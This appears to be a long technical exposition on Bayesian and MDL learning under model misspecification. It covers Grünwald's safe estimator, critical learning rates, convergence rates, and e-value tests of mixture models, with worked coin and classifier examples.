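In the regression experiment, the averaged forecast gains its advantage at the easy points, where all the predictors are zero. Like the lines that cross at x = 0, the elements in the posterior make nearly the same predictions there and different ones elsewhere, so their average has a smaller variance at the easy points than at the others.

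This can hide large errors. For example, let v be the variance of the best-in-model distribution, and suppose the predictive distribution is normal everywhere. At the easy points, it has the correct mean and a variance of v/4, so its log loss is ½ ln 4 = 0.693 nats per point lower than that of the best-in-model distribution. At the other points, its variance is v but its mean is wrong by d, which adds d²/(2v) nats per point. As there are equally many points of each kind, the two distributions have the same average log loss when d² is 1.386v. The average squared error, however, rises from v to 1.693v, an increase of 69 percent. A still smaller variance at the easy points could offset even larger errors elsewhere.

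This also helps to explain why the posterior moves to complex submodels. A submodel's posterior weight is proportional to its prior weight times the probability it assigned to the data, which depends on how well its averaged forecasts have done so far. A submodel with the four relevant predictors soon has well-determined coefficients, so its forecasts become nearly those of a single element. With 50 predictors and fewer than 100 observations, the coefficients remain uncertain, and averaging over them still produces a variance that changes from point to point. This larger submodel gains weight because it describes the noise better, although its regression function is worse. If this explanation is right, the advantage should last longer with more predictors, as it did in the experiments.

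A good log score can accompany bad predictions even when there is nothing to learn. Grünwald and Langford give an example with three classifiers. In each case, one classifier chosen at random is right, and the other two both predict the result of one fair coin toss. Each classifier errs on one third of cases, so coding the labels with any one of them takes 0.918 bits per label. An even mixture of the three, with θ at 0, gives the true label probability 1 when all three agree and 1/3 when two are wrong. Each happens half the time, so the mixture takes only 0.79 bits per label on average. But when two are wrong they outvote the third, so predicting the more probable label gives an error rate of one half.

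Adding all the mixtures to the model would therefore not solve the problem in this example, because the posterior could then converge to the distribution with the shortest code, which classifies no better than a coin toss. The mixture is still the right choice for somebody who only wants to compress the labels. Grünwald and van Ommen likewise consider standard Bayes perfectly adequate when the aim is a small log loss.

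Barron's bound limits the number of errors a Bayesian can make in classification. Whenever a Bayesian predicts the wrong label, the predictive distribution gives the true label a probability of at most 1/2, so encoding that label takes at least one bit. The number of errors therefore cannot exceed the total code length in bits. Grünwald and Langford use this to show that the average error rate over a long sequence is at most about H(μ), the binary entropy of the best classifier's error rate μ. If μ is 5 percent, the limit is 29 percent. If μ is 20 percent, the limit is 72 percent, which is worse than the 50 percent error rate of random guessing.

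### Is this inconsistency?

A learning method is consistent here if, with enough data, it converges to the best-in-model distribution. Grünwald and Langford proved that Bayesian and MDL learning can be inconsistent for classification. Grünwald and van Ommen also use the word "inconsistency" in the title of their regression paper, but they acknowledge that their experiments do not prove it. Standard Bayes recovered when the maximum number of predictors was 50 or 100. It also recovered in a second experiment, where the learner used a single model with all 50 predictors instead of choosing among submodels.

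Theory predicts recovery when the number of predictors is finite. De Blasi and Walker proved in 2013 that, even when the model is wrong, the posterior eventually concentrates near the best distribution in the model if finitely many small neighbourhoods can cover the model. The regression model meets this condition when the number of predictors has a maximum, but not when it is infinite. Other theorems of this kind, including Kleijn and van der Vaart's, also need stronger conditions than the corresponding results for correct models.

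The claim of inconsistency is therefore about a model with infinitely many predictors, which nobody can simulate. The theorem's condition fails for that model, but its conclusion could still hold. Inconsistency is plausible but remains a conjecture, supported by two results. Recovery came later with 100 predictors than with 50, which suggests that it might never come if the number of predictors has no limit, and Grünwald and Langford proved such a failure in a related problem. Grünwald and van Ommen reply that even if one rejects the word "inconsistency", a serious problem remains at finite sample sizes. The experiments support this weaker claim, because an analyst with 100 observations gets poor and overconfident predictions whether or not the posterior would eventually recover.

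It is less clear how often this happens outside simulations. Grünwald and van Ommen admit that they chose their source to cause trouble, and that an analyst who looked at the data would probably notice the pile of points at zero. In a 2016 master's thesis, De Heide found similar overfitting in daily maximum temperatures at Seattle airport and in air pollution measurements from London. In both data sets the noise appears to vary, as it did in the simulations. But in an earlier test, in 2013, Jansen found that standard Bayes did slightly better on most of the real data sets he tried than a method that chose the learning rate from the data. Grünwald and van Ommen did not regard this comparison as a proper test, because that method did worse than their own on the simulated data.

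## How does Grünwald's two-component test work?

In the example with 1,000 labels, the classifier that won by chance had a name of about 600 bits and made no errors. It would have lost if each bit of its name had counted double. *Safe Learning* turns this idea into a method that penalizes long names more heavily when the misspecification appears to be bad. The method detects bad misspecification by mixing the leading distribution with one other element of the model.

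### Making names more expensive

The method applies to a model with countably many elements. Each element p has a prior probability W(p) and a description length L(p) = −ln W(p). For a factor κ of at least 1, the leading distribution p̈ is the element that minimises

−ln p(zⁿ) + κ L(p).

When κ = 1, this is the ordinary two-part code. Dividing the sum by κ and setting η = 1/κ gives −ln(W(p) p(zⁿ)^η), so using κ above 1 has the same effect as using a MAP rule with a learning rate η below 1.

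In the classifier example, the lucky classifier takes 1,200 bits at κ = 2 and the best classifier takes about 724. Classifiers with shorter names and a few errors do not change the result, because each of them takes at least about 820 bits.

Always using a large κ would waste data. Suppose the best element saves 0.01 nats per observation over a simpler one, but its name is 20 nats longer. The learner will switch to it after about 2,000 observations if κ is 1, and after about 12,000 if κ is 6. Grünwald therefore uses the data to choose κ.

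### Searching for a partner

For each κ under consideration, the test has four steps:

1. Find the leading distribution p̈ for this κ.
2. List the possible partners, which are the elements p′ whose description length is no greater than that of p̈, rounded up to a whole number.
3. For each partner, find the weight λ between 0 and 1 at which the outcome-level mixture gives the data the highest likelihood.
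4. Take the partner with the largest gain over p̈.

The gain in the last step is what Grünwald calls the convexity lack. Up to scaling factors, it is

CL(η) = (1/η) max Σᵢ ln((1−λ) + λ (p′(zᵢ)/p̈(zᵢ))^η),

where the maximum runs over the partners and the weights. At η = 1 this is the ordinary mixture gain. At smaller η, the learner raises each probability to the power η before mixing, and the factor 1/η converts the result back to ordinary code length. The convexity lack is never negative, because λ = 0 gives a gain of zero. Finding the best weight for one partner is easy, since the sum is a concave function of λ and has no misleading local peaks.

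Two components are enough in principle, because under bad misspecification some mixture of the best distribution in the model with one other distribution in the model always improves on the best one alone.

The limit on the partner's description length prevents false alarms. In the classifier example at κ = 2, the leading distribution is the best classifier. Without the limit, the learner could choose the lucky classifier as its partner, set λ = 1, and save all 722 bits. At λ = 1 the saving is the same for every η, so lowering the learning rate would never remove the false alarm. With the limit, only classifiers with descriptions of about one bit are eligible. At most 2ᵇ elements can have a prior probability of 2⁻ᵇ or more, so there are too few eligible classifiers for one to save that much by chance.

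Now suppose the leading distribution is a complicated element that has overfitted, while the best-in-model distribution, q, has a shorter name. Then q is an eligible partner. On fresh data, mixing a little of q into a worse leading distribution always helps, whatever the learning rate. The slope of the expected gain at λ = 0, before the division by η, is

E*[(q(Z)/p̈(Z))^η] − 1 ≥ η (D(P*‖p̈) − D(P*‖q)),

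because eˣ is at least 1 + x. The right-hand side is positive whenever p̈ is further from the truth than q. But the test has to use the same data that put p̈ in the lead, and on those data luck can hide the gain.

### The critical learning rate

The criterion for when mixing helps also works with powers. No mixture of the elements' η-th powers improves on the η-th power of q exactly when

E*[(p(Z)/q(Z))^η] ≤ 1 for every p in the model.

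The critical learning rate, η_crit, is the largest η up to 1 for which this holds. If the model is correct or convex, η_crit is 1.

For a single rival p, the left-hand side is a convex function of η. It equals 1 at η = 0, and its slope there is −(D(P*‖p) − D(P*‖q)). If p is worse than q, this slope is negative, so the function first falls below 1. It may later rise above 1, and if it does, it stays above. So if the condition holds at one learning rate, it holds at all smaller ones.

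In the example of the coin that lands 1 with probability 0.4, where the model has only a 0.1 coin and a 0.9 coin, the condition reads

0.4 × 9^η + 0.6 × 9^(−η) ≤ 1.

The two sides are equal when 9^η = 1.5, so η_crit = ln 1.5 / ln 9 ≈ 0.185. Raising the probabilities 0.1 and 0.9 to this power and rescaling them to sum to 1 gives 0.4 and 0.6. Lowering the learning rate moves both coins toward the fair coin, and at η_crit one of them matches the true probability. At any smaller η, the true probability lies outside the interval between the two tempered coins, so mixing cannot help.

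van Erven, Grünwald and colleagues (2015), in *Fast Rates in Statistical and Online Learning*, extended this inequality, the central condition, to losses other than code length. The loss of a predictor f then takes the place of −ln p, and exp(−η × loss) serves as a "pseudoprobability". Under mild assumptions, they show, the central condition is equivalent to a geometric one, that no mixture of pseudoprobabilities has a smaller expected code length than the best single predictor.

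### Choosing κ from the data

The learner cannot calculate the critical learning rate because it depends on the unknown true distribution. Grünwald's safe estimator uses the convexity lack instead. For each κ, it adds a penalty based on the convexity lack to the two-part code length, then selects the κ with the smallest total. Increasing κ lengthens the names but reduces the penalty, which disappears when κ is large enough.

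Suppose 500 tosses of the coin produce 200 1s, and the two coins in the model have equal prior probabilities. The 0.1 coin scores better than the other coin at every κ, with a code length of 492.1 nats for the tosses. The table shows the convexity lack without the constants in Grünwald's penalty. The total is the sum of the code length of the tosses, κ ln 2 for the coin's name, and the convexity lack.

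| κ | η | Tempered coins | Best weight on the second coin | Convexity lack (nats) | Total (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.10 and 0.90 | 0.375 | 155.6 | 648.4 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 and 0.75 | 0.30 | 54.1 | 547.6 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.37 and 0.63 | 0.13 | 4.9 | 499.8 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.39 and 0.61 | 0.04 | 0.3 | 495.9 |
| 6 | 0.167 | 0.41 and 0.59 | 0 | 0 | 496.3 |

The total is smallest at κ = 5, where η is slightly above the critical 0.185. If the penalty is 18 times the convexity lack, the total is smallest at κ = 6 instead. The learner chooses the 0.1 coin either way. In a larger model, the choice of κ can change which element the learner chooses, as it does for the classifiers.

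### Why the convexity lack is small at a low enough learning rate

*Safe Learning* proves that the convexity lack is small when η is at most the critical learning rate. The proof uses Markov's inequality and a union bound. By Markov's inequality, a nonnegative quantity with expectation at most 1 exceeds 1/δ with probability at most δ. By the union bound, the probability that at least one of many possible failures occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities.

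First fix two elements p and p′ and a weight λ, and compare their mixture with q. For one observation, the ratio is

((1−λ) p(Z)^η + λ p′(Z)^η) / q(Z)^η.

At a subcritical η, the ratio of the mixture to q on a single observation has expectation at most 1, because it is an average of two ratios that each have expectation at most 1. The observations are independent, so the product of the mixture's ratios over n observations also has expectation at most 1. By Markov's inequality, the mixture is therefore very unlikely to beat q by a large factor.

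The learner, however, chooses p, p′ and λ after seeing the data. The union bound accounts for the choice of p and p′ by dividing the allowed failure probability δ among all pairs, giving each pair (p, p′) a share of δ W(p) W(p′). This adds L(p) + L(p′) to the gain that chance can produce. Searching over all weights λ adds at most ln(n+1).

This limits the gain over q, but the convexity lack is a gain over p̈. Since p̈ minimises the two-part code length, it satisfies

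η ln(q(zⁿ)/p̈(zⁿ)) ≤ L(q) − L(p̈).

Combining the two bounds cancels L(p̈). With probability at least 1−δ,

η CL(η) ≤ L(p′) + L(q) + ln(n+1) + ln(1/δ),

where p′ is the partner with the largest gain. The bound grows with the partner's description length, which is why the test limits it. Under that limit, L(p′) exceeds L(p̈) by at most the rounding.

For the two coins, 500 tosses and δ = 0.01, the right-hand side is 12.2 nats. At η = 1, η CL(η) is 155.6 nats, and at η = 0.5 it is 27.1 nats, both above the limit for a subcritical learning rate. At η = 0.25 it is 1.2 nats, well within the limit, even though 0.25 is above the critical learning rate of 0.185. The expected gain per toss at η = 0.25 is so small that it would take about 6,000 tosses to exceed the limit.

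A small convexity lack does not guarantee that the learning rate is subcritical or that the leading distribution is good, because the theorem only works in the other direction. In the classifier example at κ = 1, the leading classifier has made no errors and gives every observed label probability 1, so no partner can improve on it. Its convexity lack is therefore zero, but it does worse on new cases than the best classifier.

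The only sign of a problem is the classifier's 600-bit name. If the learner added the convexity lack to the code length, it would still choose κ = 1, with a total of 600 bits against about 724 at κ = 2. To guard against such accidents, a method has to penalize long names more heavily than this sum does, which is one reason the constants in the penalty matter.

### How close does the estimator come to the best distribution?

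If the critical learning rate were known, the learner could use it directly. Grünwald, in *The Safe Bayesian*, gives inequalities that lead to a simple bound for this case. They allow the expected ratio to be slightly above 1. For a slack u ≥ 0, η_crit(u) is the largest η up to 1 at which

ln E*[(p(Z)/q(Z))^η] ≤ u/n for every p in the model.

Over n observations, this slack can increase the expected product of the ratios by a factor of at most eᵘ. For any η up to half of η_crit(u), the two-part estimator then satisfies

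E*[D(P*‖p̈) − D(P*‖q)] ≤ C (L(q) + u) / (ηn), with C = 2 + 4η ln V.

Here V is twice the largest ratio between the probabilities that two elements assign to the same outcome. The drawback of a low learning rate is that halving η roughly doubles the bound.

For the two coins, V is 18. With 500 tosses, u = 0 and η at half its critical value, the bound is 0.046 nats per toss. The 0.9 coin's expected log loss is 0.439 nats per toss higher than the 0.1 coin's, so the bound implies that the learner chooses the 0.9 coin with probability at most about 10 percent, while the actual probability is a few in a million.

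The safe estimator achieves a bound of a similar form without being given the critical learning rate, but with much larger constants. This bound applies to the distribution that the learner selects and does not show that the selected κ is close to 1/η_crit. Grünwald later made the same distinction for SafeBayes, which chooses the learning rate by sequential prediction. He notes that SafeBayes might choose an η far above the critical one, so he claims only that it performs as well as it would if it were given the best learning rate.

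### From 1/n to 1/√n

When the model is correct or convex, no slack is needed, and the excess divergence is of order L(q)/n. The same rate holds for a wrong, non-convex model as long as η_crit is a positive constant. In that case, lowering the learning rate only multiplies the bound by a constant, regardless of the sample size.

At worst, η_crit is zero or too small to be useful, and the learner has to rely on the slack. A lemma in *Safe Learning* gives the lower limit

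η_crit(u) ≥ √(u/n) / (2 ln V).

The square root appears because the log ratio ln(p(Z)/q(Z)) has an expectation of at most zero and lies between −ln V and ln V. The logarithm of the expected ratio is therefore at most about η²(ln V)²/2, which stays below u/n if η is of order √(u/n)/ln V. Setting u = L(q) gives an excess of order ln V × √(L(q)/n). For the two coins with n = 500 and u = 1, the lower limit on the critical rate is 0.0077, about one twenty-fourth of the actual value.

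Classification shows what lies between these extremes. Under the 0/1 loss, which is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, the pseudoprobability of a label falls by a factor e^(−η) if the classifier gets it wrong. Suppose a rival disagrees with the best classifier on a fraction d of cases, and that the best classifier is right on those cases with probability ½ + m. The expected ratio is

1 − d + d ((½ + m) e^(−η) + (½ − m) e^η),

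which is at most 1 when η ≤ ln((½ + m)/(½ − m)). The fraction d has dropped out, so only the margin m matters. With m = 0.1, the critical learning rate against this rival is 0.41, and with m = 0.01 it is 0.04. If every rival has a margin above some fixed positive value, the learner can use a constant learning rate and converge at the 1/n rate.

Tsybakov's margin condition allows some cases with small margins, as long as they are rare. A generalisation, the Bernstein condition, requires that for every predictor f

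E*[(loss of f − loss of the best)²] ≤ B (E*[loss of f − loss of the best])^β,

for some constant B and an exponent β between 0 and 1. For classifiers, the left-hand side is the fraction d of cases on which the two disagree, and the expectation on the right is 2md. A margin bounded away from zero therefore gives β = 1, while β = 0 puts no real restriction on the problem. van Erven and colleagues prove that, for bounded losses, the Bernstein condition is equivalent to a version of the central condition in which η may shrink as the slack does. In simple models, the best learning rate is then of order n^(−(1−β)/(2−β)), and the excess loss shrinks like n^(−1/(2−β)), up to logarithmic factors.

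| Case | Learning rate | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1, or η_crit a positive constant | constant | 1/n |
| β = 1/2 | n^(−1/3) | n^(−2/3) |
| β = 0, the worst case | n^(−1/2) | n^(−1/2) |

If the best element takes 10 nats to encode and there are 10,000 observations, L(q)/n is 0.001 and its square root is 0.032, so the square-root penalty is about 32 times as large. The rule based on Blumer and colleagues' bound, which found the best classifier where MDL failed, always uses the square-root penalty. According to *Safe Learning*, the safe estimator achieves the optimal rates under conditions such as Tsybakov's, and it can use the smaller penalty in situations where nobody had shown this was possible.

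### Restrictions and costs

All these results for the 2011 method assume that V is finite. This always holds for classifiers with the 0/1 loss, because the pseudoprobabilities of two classifiers differ by a factor of at most e. For classifiers converted into probabilities with a free error rate θ, it holds only if θ stays away from 0 and 1. For example, the largest ratio is 99 when θ is between 0.01 and 0.99. Normal distributions with different means violate the assumption, because the ratio of their densities grows without limit in the tails. Grünwald called this assumption a serious restriction for density estimation and unbounded losses in general.

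A bounded ratio rules out elements that look good in almost every sample but are bad on average. For example, an element might predict slightly better than q on nearly all observations, but lose ten million nats on one in a million. Its expected loss is about 10 nats per observation higher than q's, but a sample of 1,000 observations has only about a 0.1 percent chance of showing this. Grünwald and Mehta later replaced the bounded ratio with a weaker requirement, the witness condition. It requires, roughly, that if an element is worse than the best one, an observation has a non-negligible probability of showing it. The condition allows many unbounded and even heavy-tailed losses. However, their results concern how well a learner does at a suitable learning rate, and do not extend the 2011 test for finding one.

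The size of the constants is a separate problem. In *The Safe Bayesian*, Grünwald reports that the constants in his 2011 bounds are of order V, while those for SafeBayes are of order ln V. For the two coins, V is 18 and ln V is 2.9. With a constant of 18 instead of about 3, the coin bound would rise from 0.046 to 0.27 nats per toss, more than half of what the learner loses by choosing the wrong coin. The bounds still show how the error shrinks as data accumulate, but they are not very informative for a sample of a few hundred observations.

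The search for a partner can also take a lot of computation. A leading distribution with a 20-bit name may have about a million eligible partners, and the learner has to find the best weight for each one and repeat the search for each κ. With a 600-bit name the search is infeasible. The method also requires a countable model, so continuous regression coefficients have to be rounded to a grid. Grünwald considered the restriction to countable models severe and the computation much heavier than for SafeBayes. Unlike SafeBayes, however, the 2011 method gives the same answer whatever the order of the data, and it outputs a single element of the model, whereas SafeBayes has to average the posteriors from all stages of the data.

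## How much extra compression is enough to reject a model?

The two-component test uses the mixture gain to choose a learning rate. An analyst may instead want to know whether the gain is too large to be due to chance if the model is correct. A short inequality sets the threshold, provided the analyst accounts for the search that produced the rival code.

### The no-hypercompression inequality

Let p be a distribution for the whole data sequence, and let q be a rival that the analyst fixes before seeing any data. If the data Z come from p, the expected ratio of the two probabilities is

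E_p[q(Z)/p(Z)] = Σ p(z) × q(z)/p(z) = Σ q(z) ≤ 1,

where the sums run over the sequences to which p gives a positive probability. By Markov's inequality, the ratio reaches e^K with probability at most e^(−K). It reaches e^K exactly when the code for q is at least K nats shorter than the code for p, so

P(q saves K nats or more) ≤ e^(−K).

This is the no-hypercompression inequality, which Grünwald and van Ommen used to interpret the 30-nat advantage in their regression experiment. Grünwald's counting argument for the fair coin is a special case, with 2 in place of e because the saving is measured in bits. The inequality holds for any sample size and doesn't require independent observations. A saving of ln 20 = 3.0 nats, or 4.3 bits, keeps the probability of a false alarm to at most 5 percent. For 1 percent, the threshold is 4.6 nats.

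However, a rival fixed in advance can be a bad guess. Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi (2026), in *Bayes, E-values, and Testing*, simulated a coin that lands 1 with probability 0.55 and tested whether it was fair, using a coin with probability 0.8 as the rival. The rival was further from the truth than the fair coin and did worse by an average of 0.154 nats per toss. It never reached the threshold in 500 runs of 300 tosses. An analyst would therefore rather use the data to choose the rival.

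### Paying for the search

Suppose the model contains only the 0.1 coin and the 0.9 coin, and the analyst picks the mixture weight λ that fits best after seeing 50 tosses. If the 0.1 coin is the true one, the expected ratio of the fitted mixture's probability to the true coin's is 6.24, which is above 1. The proof fails at the step that sums the rival's probabilities over all sequences, because the rival now depends on the sequence. The sum is 6.24 here, so Markov's inequality only guarantees a bound of 6.24 × e^(−K). For every possible set of n labels, the infinite list of classifiers from the earlier example contains one that fits perfectly. The sum is then 2ⁿ, and the bound is useless.

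One fix is to put a prior over all the rivals in the search and treat their sequence-level mixture as a single rival. This mixture doesn't depend on the data, so the inequality applies to it. As with any sequence-level mixture, its code is at most −ln w longer than the code of any rival with prior weight w. The analyst can therefore pick the best rival after seeing the data, provided they subtract −ln w from its gain.

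The weight λ is continuous, so it needs a slightly different argument, which starts by giving λ a uniform prior between 0 and 1. The outcome-level mixture of p and p′ is a product of n sums, and multiplying it out gives one term for each way of assigning the observations to p and p′. A term that assigns k observations to p′ contains the factor λᵏ(1−λ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. This factor is largest at λ = k/n, and its average under the uniform prior is 1/((n+1) C(n,k)), where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k observations out of n. Multiplying the largest value by C(n,k) gives a binomial probability, which is at most 1, so the average is at least the largest value divided by n+1. This is true of every term, so averaging over λ makes the code at most ln(n+1) nats longer than using the best λ.

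Suppose that 20 of the 50 tosses are heads (1s). Encoding the tosses with the 0.1 coin takes 49.21 nats. The best mixture, which gives 1 with probability 0.4, takes 33.65 nats, so the raw gain is 15.56 nats. The search covered two choices for p, two for p′ and all values of λ. With equal prior weights, the penalty for this search is ln(2 × 2 × 51) = 5.32 nats, which leaves a net gain of 10.24 nats. If the 0.1 coin were the true one, the probability of a net gain this large would be at most 1 in 28,000.

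### From one distribution to the whole model

To reject the model, the analyst has to rule out the 0.9 coin as well. In general, let m(z) be the model's maximum likelihood, the largest probability that any of its elements gives the data. Since m(z) is at least p(z) for every element p,

E_p[q(Z)/m(Z)] ≤ E_p[q(Z)/p(Z)] ≤ 1 for every p in the model.

The ratio q(z)/m(z) is therefore an e-value against the whole model. An e-value is a nonnegative statistic whose expectation is at most 1 under every distribution in the hypothesis, so a large value is evidence against all of them. By Markov's inequality, an analyst who rejects when the e-value reaches 1/α falsely rejects the model with probability at most α. In the coin example, the 0.1 coin has the maximum likelihood, so the e-value is about 28,000. Comparing the rival with a leading distribution that fits less well than the maximum-likelihood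 one would only test that leading distribution.

The maximum can be hard to compute in a large model. An upper bound on m(z) is enough, because a larger denominator only makes the e-value smaller.

The guarantee also covers benign misspecification if the observations are independent, because the expected ratio of an outcome-level mixture to the best distribution in the model is still at most 1. For example, if the true coin lands 1 with probability 0.05, the e-value still has at most a 5 percent chance of reaching 20. A rejection is therefore evidence of bad misspecification specifically, as long as the rival consists only of mixtures of distributions in the model.

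### Fitting on one half and testing on the other

In *Universal Inference*, Wasserman, Ramdas and Balakrishnan (2019) avoid the prior by splitting the data into two parts. The analyst fits a rival to one part with any method, then divides the probability the rival assigns to the other part by the model's maximum likelihood on that part. The rival is fixed given the first part, so this ratio is an e-value. They call the method universal because it needs neither regularity conditions nor large samples.

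If each half of the 50 tosses contains 10 heads, the fitted mixture again has probability 0.4. It saves 7.8 nats on the second half, which gives an e-value of about 2,400. But the e-value depends on the split. If the first half has 7 heads and the second has 13, fitting on the first half and testing on the second gives an e-value of about 5,000, while swapping the two halves gives only 1.25.

Averaging the two results gives about 2,500. The average of any number of e-values is itself an e-value, even if they depend on one another, so the analyst can also average over many random splits. The analyst cannot use the largest e-value instead. Polson and colleagues show why with two bets on a fair coin. One doubles the stake on heads and loses it on tails, and the other does the opposite. With a stake of 1, each bet has an expected value of 1 after the first toss, but the larger of the two is always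 2.

### Predicting each observation from the earlier ones

A prequential rival forecasts each observation from the earlier ones only, so it can learn from the data without setting any aside for fitting. The product of its forecasts is its probability for the whole sequence. The 50 tosses take 35.42 nats under the rule (r+1)/(n+2) from Dawid's coin example, which is 13.8 nats less than under the 0.1 coin, so the e-value is about 980,000. The rule takes only 1.8 nats more than the best mixture chosen with hindsight.

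A prequential rival also lets the analyst decide when to stop based on everything seen so far, but not on future observations. A sequence of statistics is an e-process if, under every distribution in the hypothesis and every such stopping rule, its expected value when the analyst stops is at most 1. For a fixed p, each new forecast multiplies the ratio of the rival's likelihood to p's by a factor whose expectation under p, given the past, is at most 1, so the ratio is an e-process. Dividing instead by the model's maximum likelihood, recomputed after each observation, never gives a larger value than dividing by the likelihood of any p in the model, so the result is an e-process against the whole model.

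By Ville's inequality, an e-process has a probability of at most 1/c of ever reaching c. To prove this, we stop the process when it first reaches c and apply Markov's inequality to its value at that moment. The bound also applies to the e-value of 28,000, because the mixture averages over the same fixed prior at every sample size.

Some good codes lack this property. The normalised maximum likelihood (NML) code, from MDL theory, gives each sequence its probability under the distribution that fits it best, divided by the sum of these probabilities over all sequences of the same length. For mixtures of the two coins and 50 tosses, that sum is the 6.24 above. The code length is then only ln 6.24 = 1.8 nats more than under the best-fitting mixture, and the e-value is about 920,000. This e-value is valid if the analyst chose the sample size of 50 in advance.

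Polson and colleagues show that NML codes do not in general give e-processes when the sample size can vary, while prequential codes do. Under the NML code for the model of all coins, the probability of a second 0 after a first 0 is 0.800 if the sequence has two tosses, 0.795 if it has three and 0.785 if it has seven, so no single forecaster can match all of these.

A small example shows how this breaks the guarantee. Suppose the coin is fair and the analyst recomputes the NML ratio after each toss. After two tosses, the ratio is 1.6 if the tosses match and 0.4 if they differ. If they differ, a third toss brings the ratio to 0.41, whatever the result. If the analyst stops after two matching tosses and otherwise tosses once more, the expected ratio is 0.5 × 1.6 + 0.5 × 0.41 = 1.005. This is only slightly above 1, but it means the ratio is not an e-process.

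Wrong rejections are much more common without any normalisation. Polson and colleagues simulated 10,000 runs of a fair coin, and stopped each run when the evidence reached 20 or after 500 tosses. With a fixed rival, they wrongly rejected the fair coin in 4.2 percent of runs. When the rival was the coin that best fit the tosses so far, with no normalisation, they rejected the fair coin in 22.5 percent. These figures measure the effect of leaving out normalisation, so they don't show how badly NML itself would do.

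| Method for 20 heads in 50 tosses | Net gain (nats) | E-value |
|---|---|---|
| Best mixture, no fee | 15.6 | not valid |
| Best mixture, with the fee of 5.3 nats | 10.2 | 28,000 |
| Exact average over the pairs and weights | 13.3 | 610,000 |
| Fit on one half, test on the other (10 heads in each) | 7.8 | 2,400 |
| Prequential forecasts | 13.8 | 980,000 |
| NML, sample size fixed in advance | 13.7 | 920,000 |

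The 5.3-nat penalty is a worst-case bound, so the exact average gives a larger value. The analyst has to choose the method before seeing which one gives the largest value.

### Why the usual chi-squared threshold fails

In classical statistics, the standard test compares twice the gain in log-likelihood with a chi-squared distribution. Samuel Wilks proved in 1938 that this works in large samples for regular models. With one extra parameter, the 5 percent threshold is a gain of 1.92 nats, much lower than the thresholds given earlier. The proof requires, among other things, that the simpler model is not on the boundary of the larger one and that the data can determine every parameter.

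Mixtures violate both conditions. Shi and Drton (2024), in *On universal inference in Gaussian mixture models*, study a case where the simple hypothesis is a standard normal distribution and the alternative is

(1−λ) N(0, 1) + λ N(t, 1),

with λ and t unknown. If the simple hypothesis is true, λ is 0, which is the end of its range, and t can be anything.

For a single value of t, the scaled slope of the gain at λ = 0 is roughly a standard normal variable. When it is positive, the gain can reach about half its square. But the analyst searches over all values of t, and values that are far apart have nearly independent slopes. As the sample size n grows, values of t further from 0 become relevant, so the search covers a larger number of nearly independent slopes. The largest gain therefore keeps growing instead of approaching a fixed distribution. John Hartigan conjectured in 1985 that twice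 the largest gain grows like ln ln n, and Liu and Shao completed the proof in 2004.

This growth is so slow that it is easy to miss in simulations, since ln ln n is 1.9 for a thousand observations and 2.6 for a million. Before the theory was complete, researchers proposed several different chi-squared distributions based on simulations. For two normal components with the same variance, Thode and colleagues reported in 1988 that twice the gain in nats had close to a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom in samples of under 1,000. Under that distribution, a gain of K nats or more has probability e^(−K), the same as the bound for a rival fixed in advance. But this result came from simulations of one model and does not provide a general guarantee.

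The problem is worse if the two components can have different variances. The analyst can then centre one component on a single observation and shrink its variance toward zero, which increases the likelihood, and so the gain, without limit.

Statisticians have modified the test in several ways to get a usable threshold. Some versions restrict the means to a bounded range, and others keep λ away from 0 and 1. The penalised test subtracts a penalty when λ is close to 0 or 1, which pushes the estimate away from the region where t is undetermined. The EM test, a later variant by Chen and Li, also uses penalties. Wasserman and colleagues considered it the only practical test of one component against two with a tractable limiting distribution. But it requires tuning parameters and only works for one-dimensional data.

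When the partner is known and only λ is unknown, as with the two coins, classical theory gives a simple threshold. In large samples, the gain is zero about half the time and otherwise follows the usual chi-squared law, so the 5 percent threshold is 1.35 nats. In 50 tosses of the 0.1 coin, the best mixture exceeds this 5.8 percent of the time. The threshold with the fee is 3.0 + 5.3 = 8.3 nats, so the finite-sample guarantee requires about six times as much gain here.

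### How much power do the safe tests lose?

Wasserman and colleagues measured the loss of power in simulations with samples of size 200 from an equal mixture of two normal distributions with means −μ and μ. They tested the hypothesis of a single component at the 10 percent level. Their split test almost never rejected it when μ was 0, and had reasonable power once μ exceeded 1. A bootstrap test, which finds its threshold by simulating from the fitted simple model, had higher power. It also kept its error rate below 10 percent, but nobody had proved that it always does so for mixtures.

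For ordinary models the loss is easier to calculate. If the data are normal with an unknown mean in many dimensions, the confidence set from the split test has about four times the squared radius of the classical one. As the sample grows, both sets shrink at the same rate.

Shi and Drton prove that, for the contaminated normal distribution above, the split test has the same detection rate as the classical likelihood ratio test. The smallest departure from the simple hypothesis that either test can detect shrinks like √((ln ln n)/n). The split test may still need more data by a constant factor, but many statisticians had expected a larger loss for mixtures.

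Part of the loss comes from Markov's inequality, which is rarely tight. An analyst can draw a random number U between 0 and 1 and reject when the e-value reaches U/α instead of 1/α. Given an e-value of E, the probability of rejection is then at most αE, which averages to at most α if the model is correct. *Randomized and Exchangeable Improvements of Markov's, Chebyshev's and Chernoff's Inequalities* (2023) reports that such refinements increased the power of universal inference in simulations with normal mixtures. The classical test was still the most powerful, but it was available only because the mixing weights were known. The drawback of randomising is that two analysts with the same data and e-value can reach different conclusions.

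The gain per observation matters more than these refinements. The coin mixture gains 0.311 nats per toss on average, so it needs about 25 tosses to cover both the fee and the 5 percent threshold. A mixture that gained only 0.01 nats per observation would need about 1,140.

An analyst may also want the threshold to rise with the sample size. In *A New Look at Bayesian Testing*, Datta, Polson and colleagues (2026) put a prior over the alternatives and choose the threshold that minimises the overall probability of error, counting both false alarms and missed departures. For regular one-parameter problems with n observations, they find that the raw gain should exceed about ½ ln n nats plus a constant that depends on the prior. The ½ ln n term is also the penalty per parameter in the information criterion BIC. For the mean of a normal distribution with variance 1, a standard normal prior and equal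 odds, the threshold is about 2.3 nats for 100 observations and 4.6 for 10,000.

Their theorem doesn't cover mixtures, but averaging over λ reduces the gain by a similar amount. In the coin example with 50 tosses, the exact average over λ reduces it by 1.5 nats, compared with ½ ln 50 ≈ 2.0 nats. So even a test with a fixed e-value threshold requires a larger raw gain as the sample grows.

### The log-optimal e-value

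Dividing by the maximum likelihood is valid, but it can waste evidence. Suppose the analyst tosses a coin twice and tests the 0.1 and 0.9 coins against the 0.4 coin. If the 0.4 coin is correct, the expected logarithm of the e-value is −0.08 nats, so on average the evidence favors the wrong coins.

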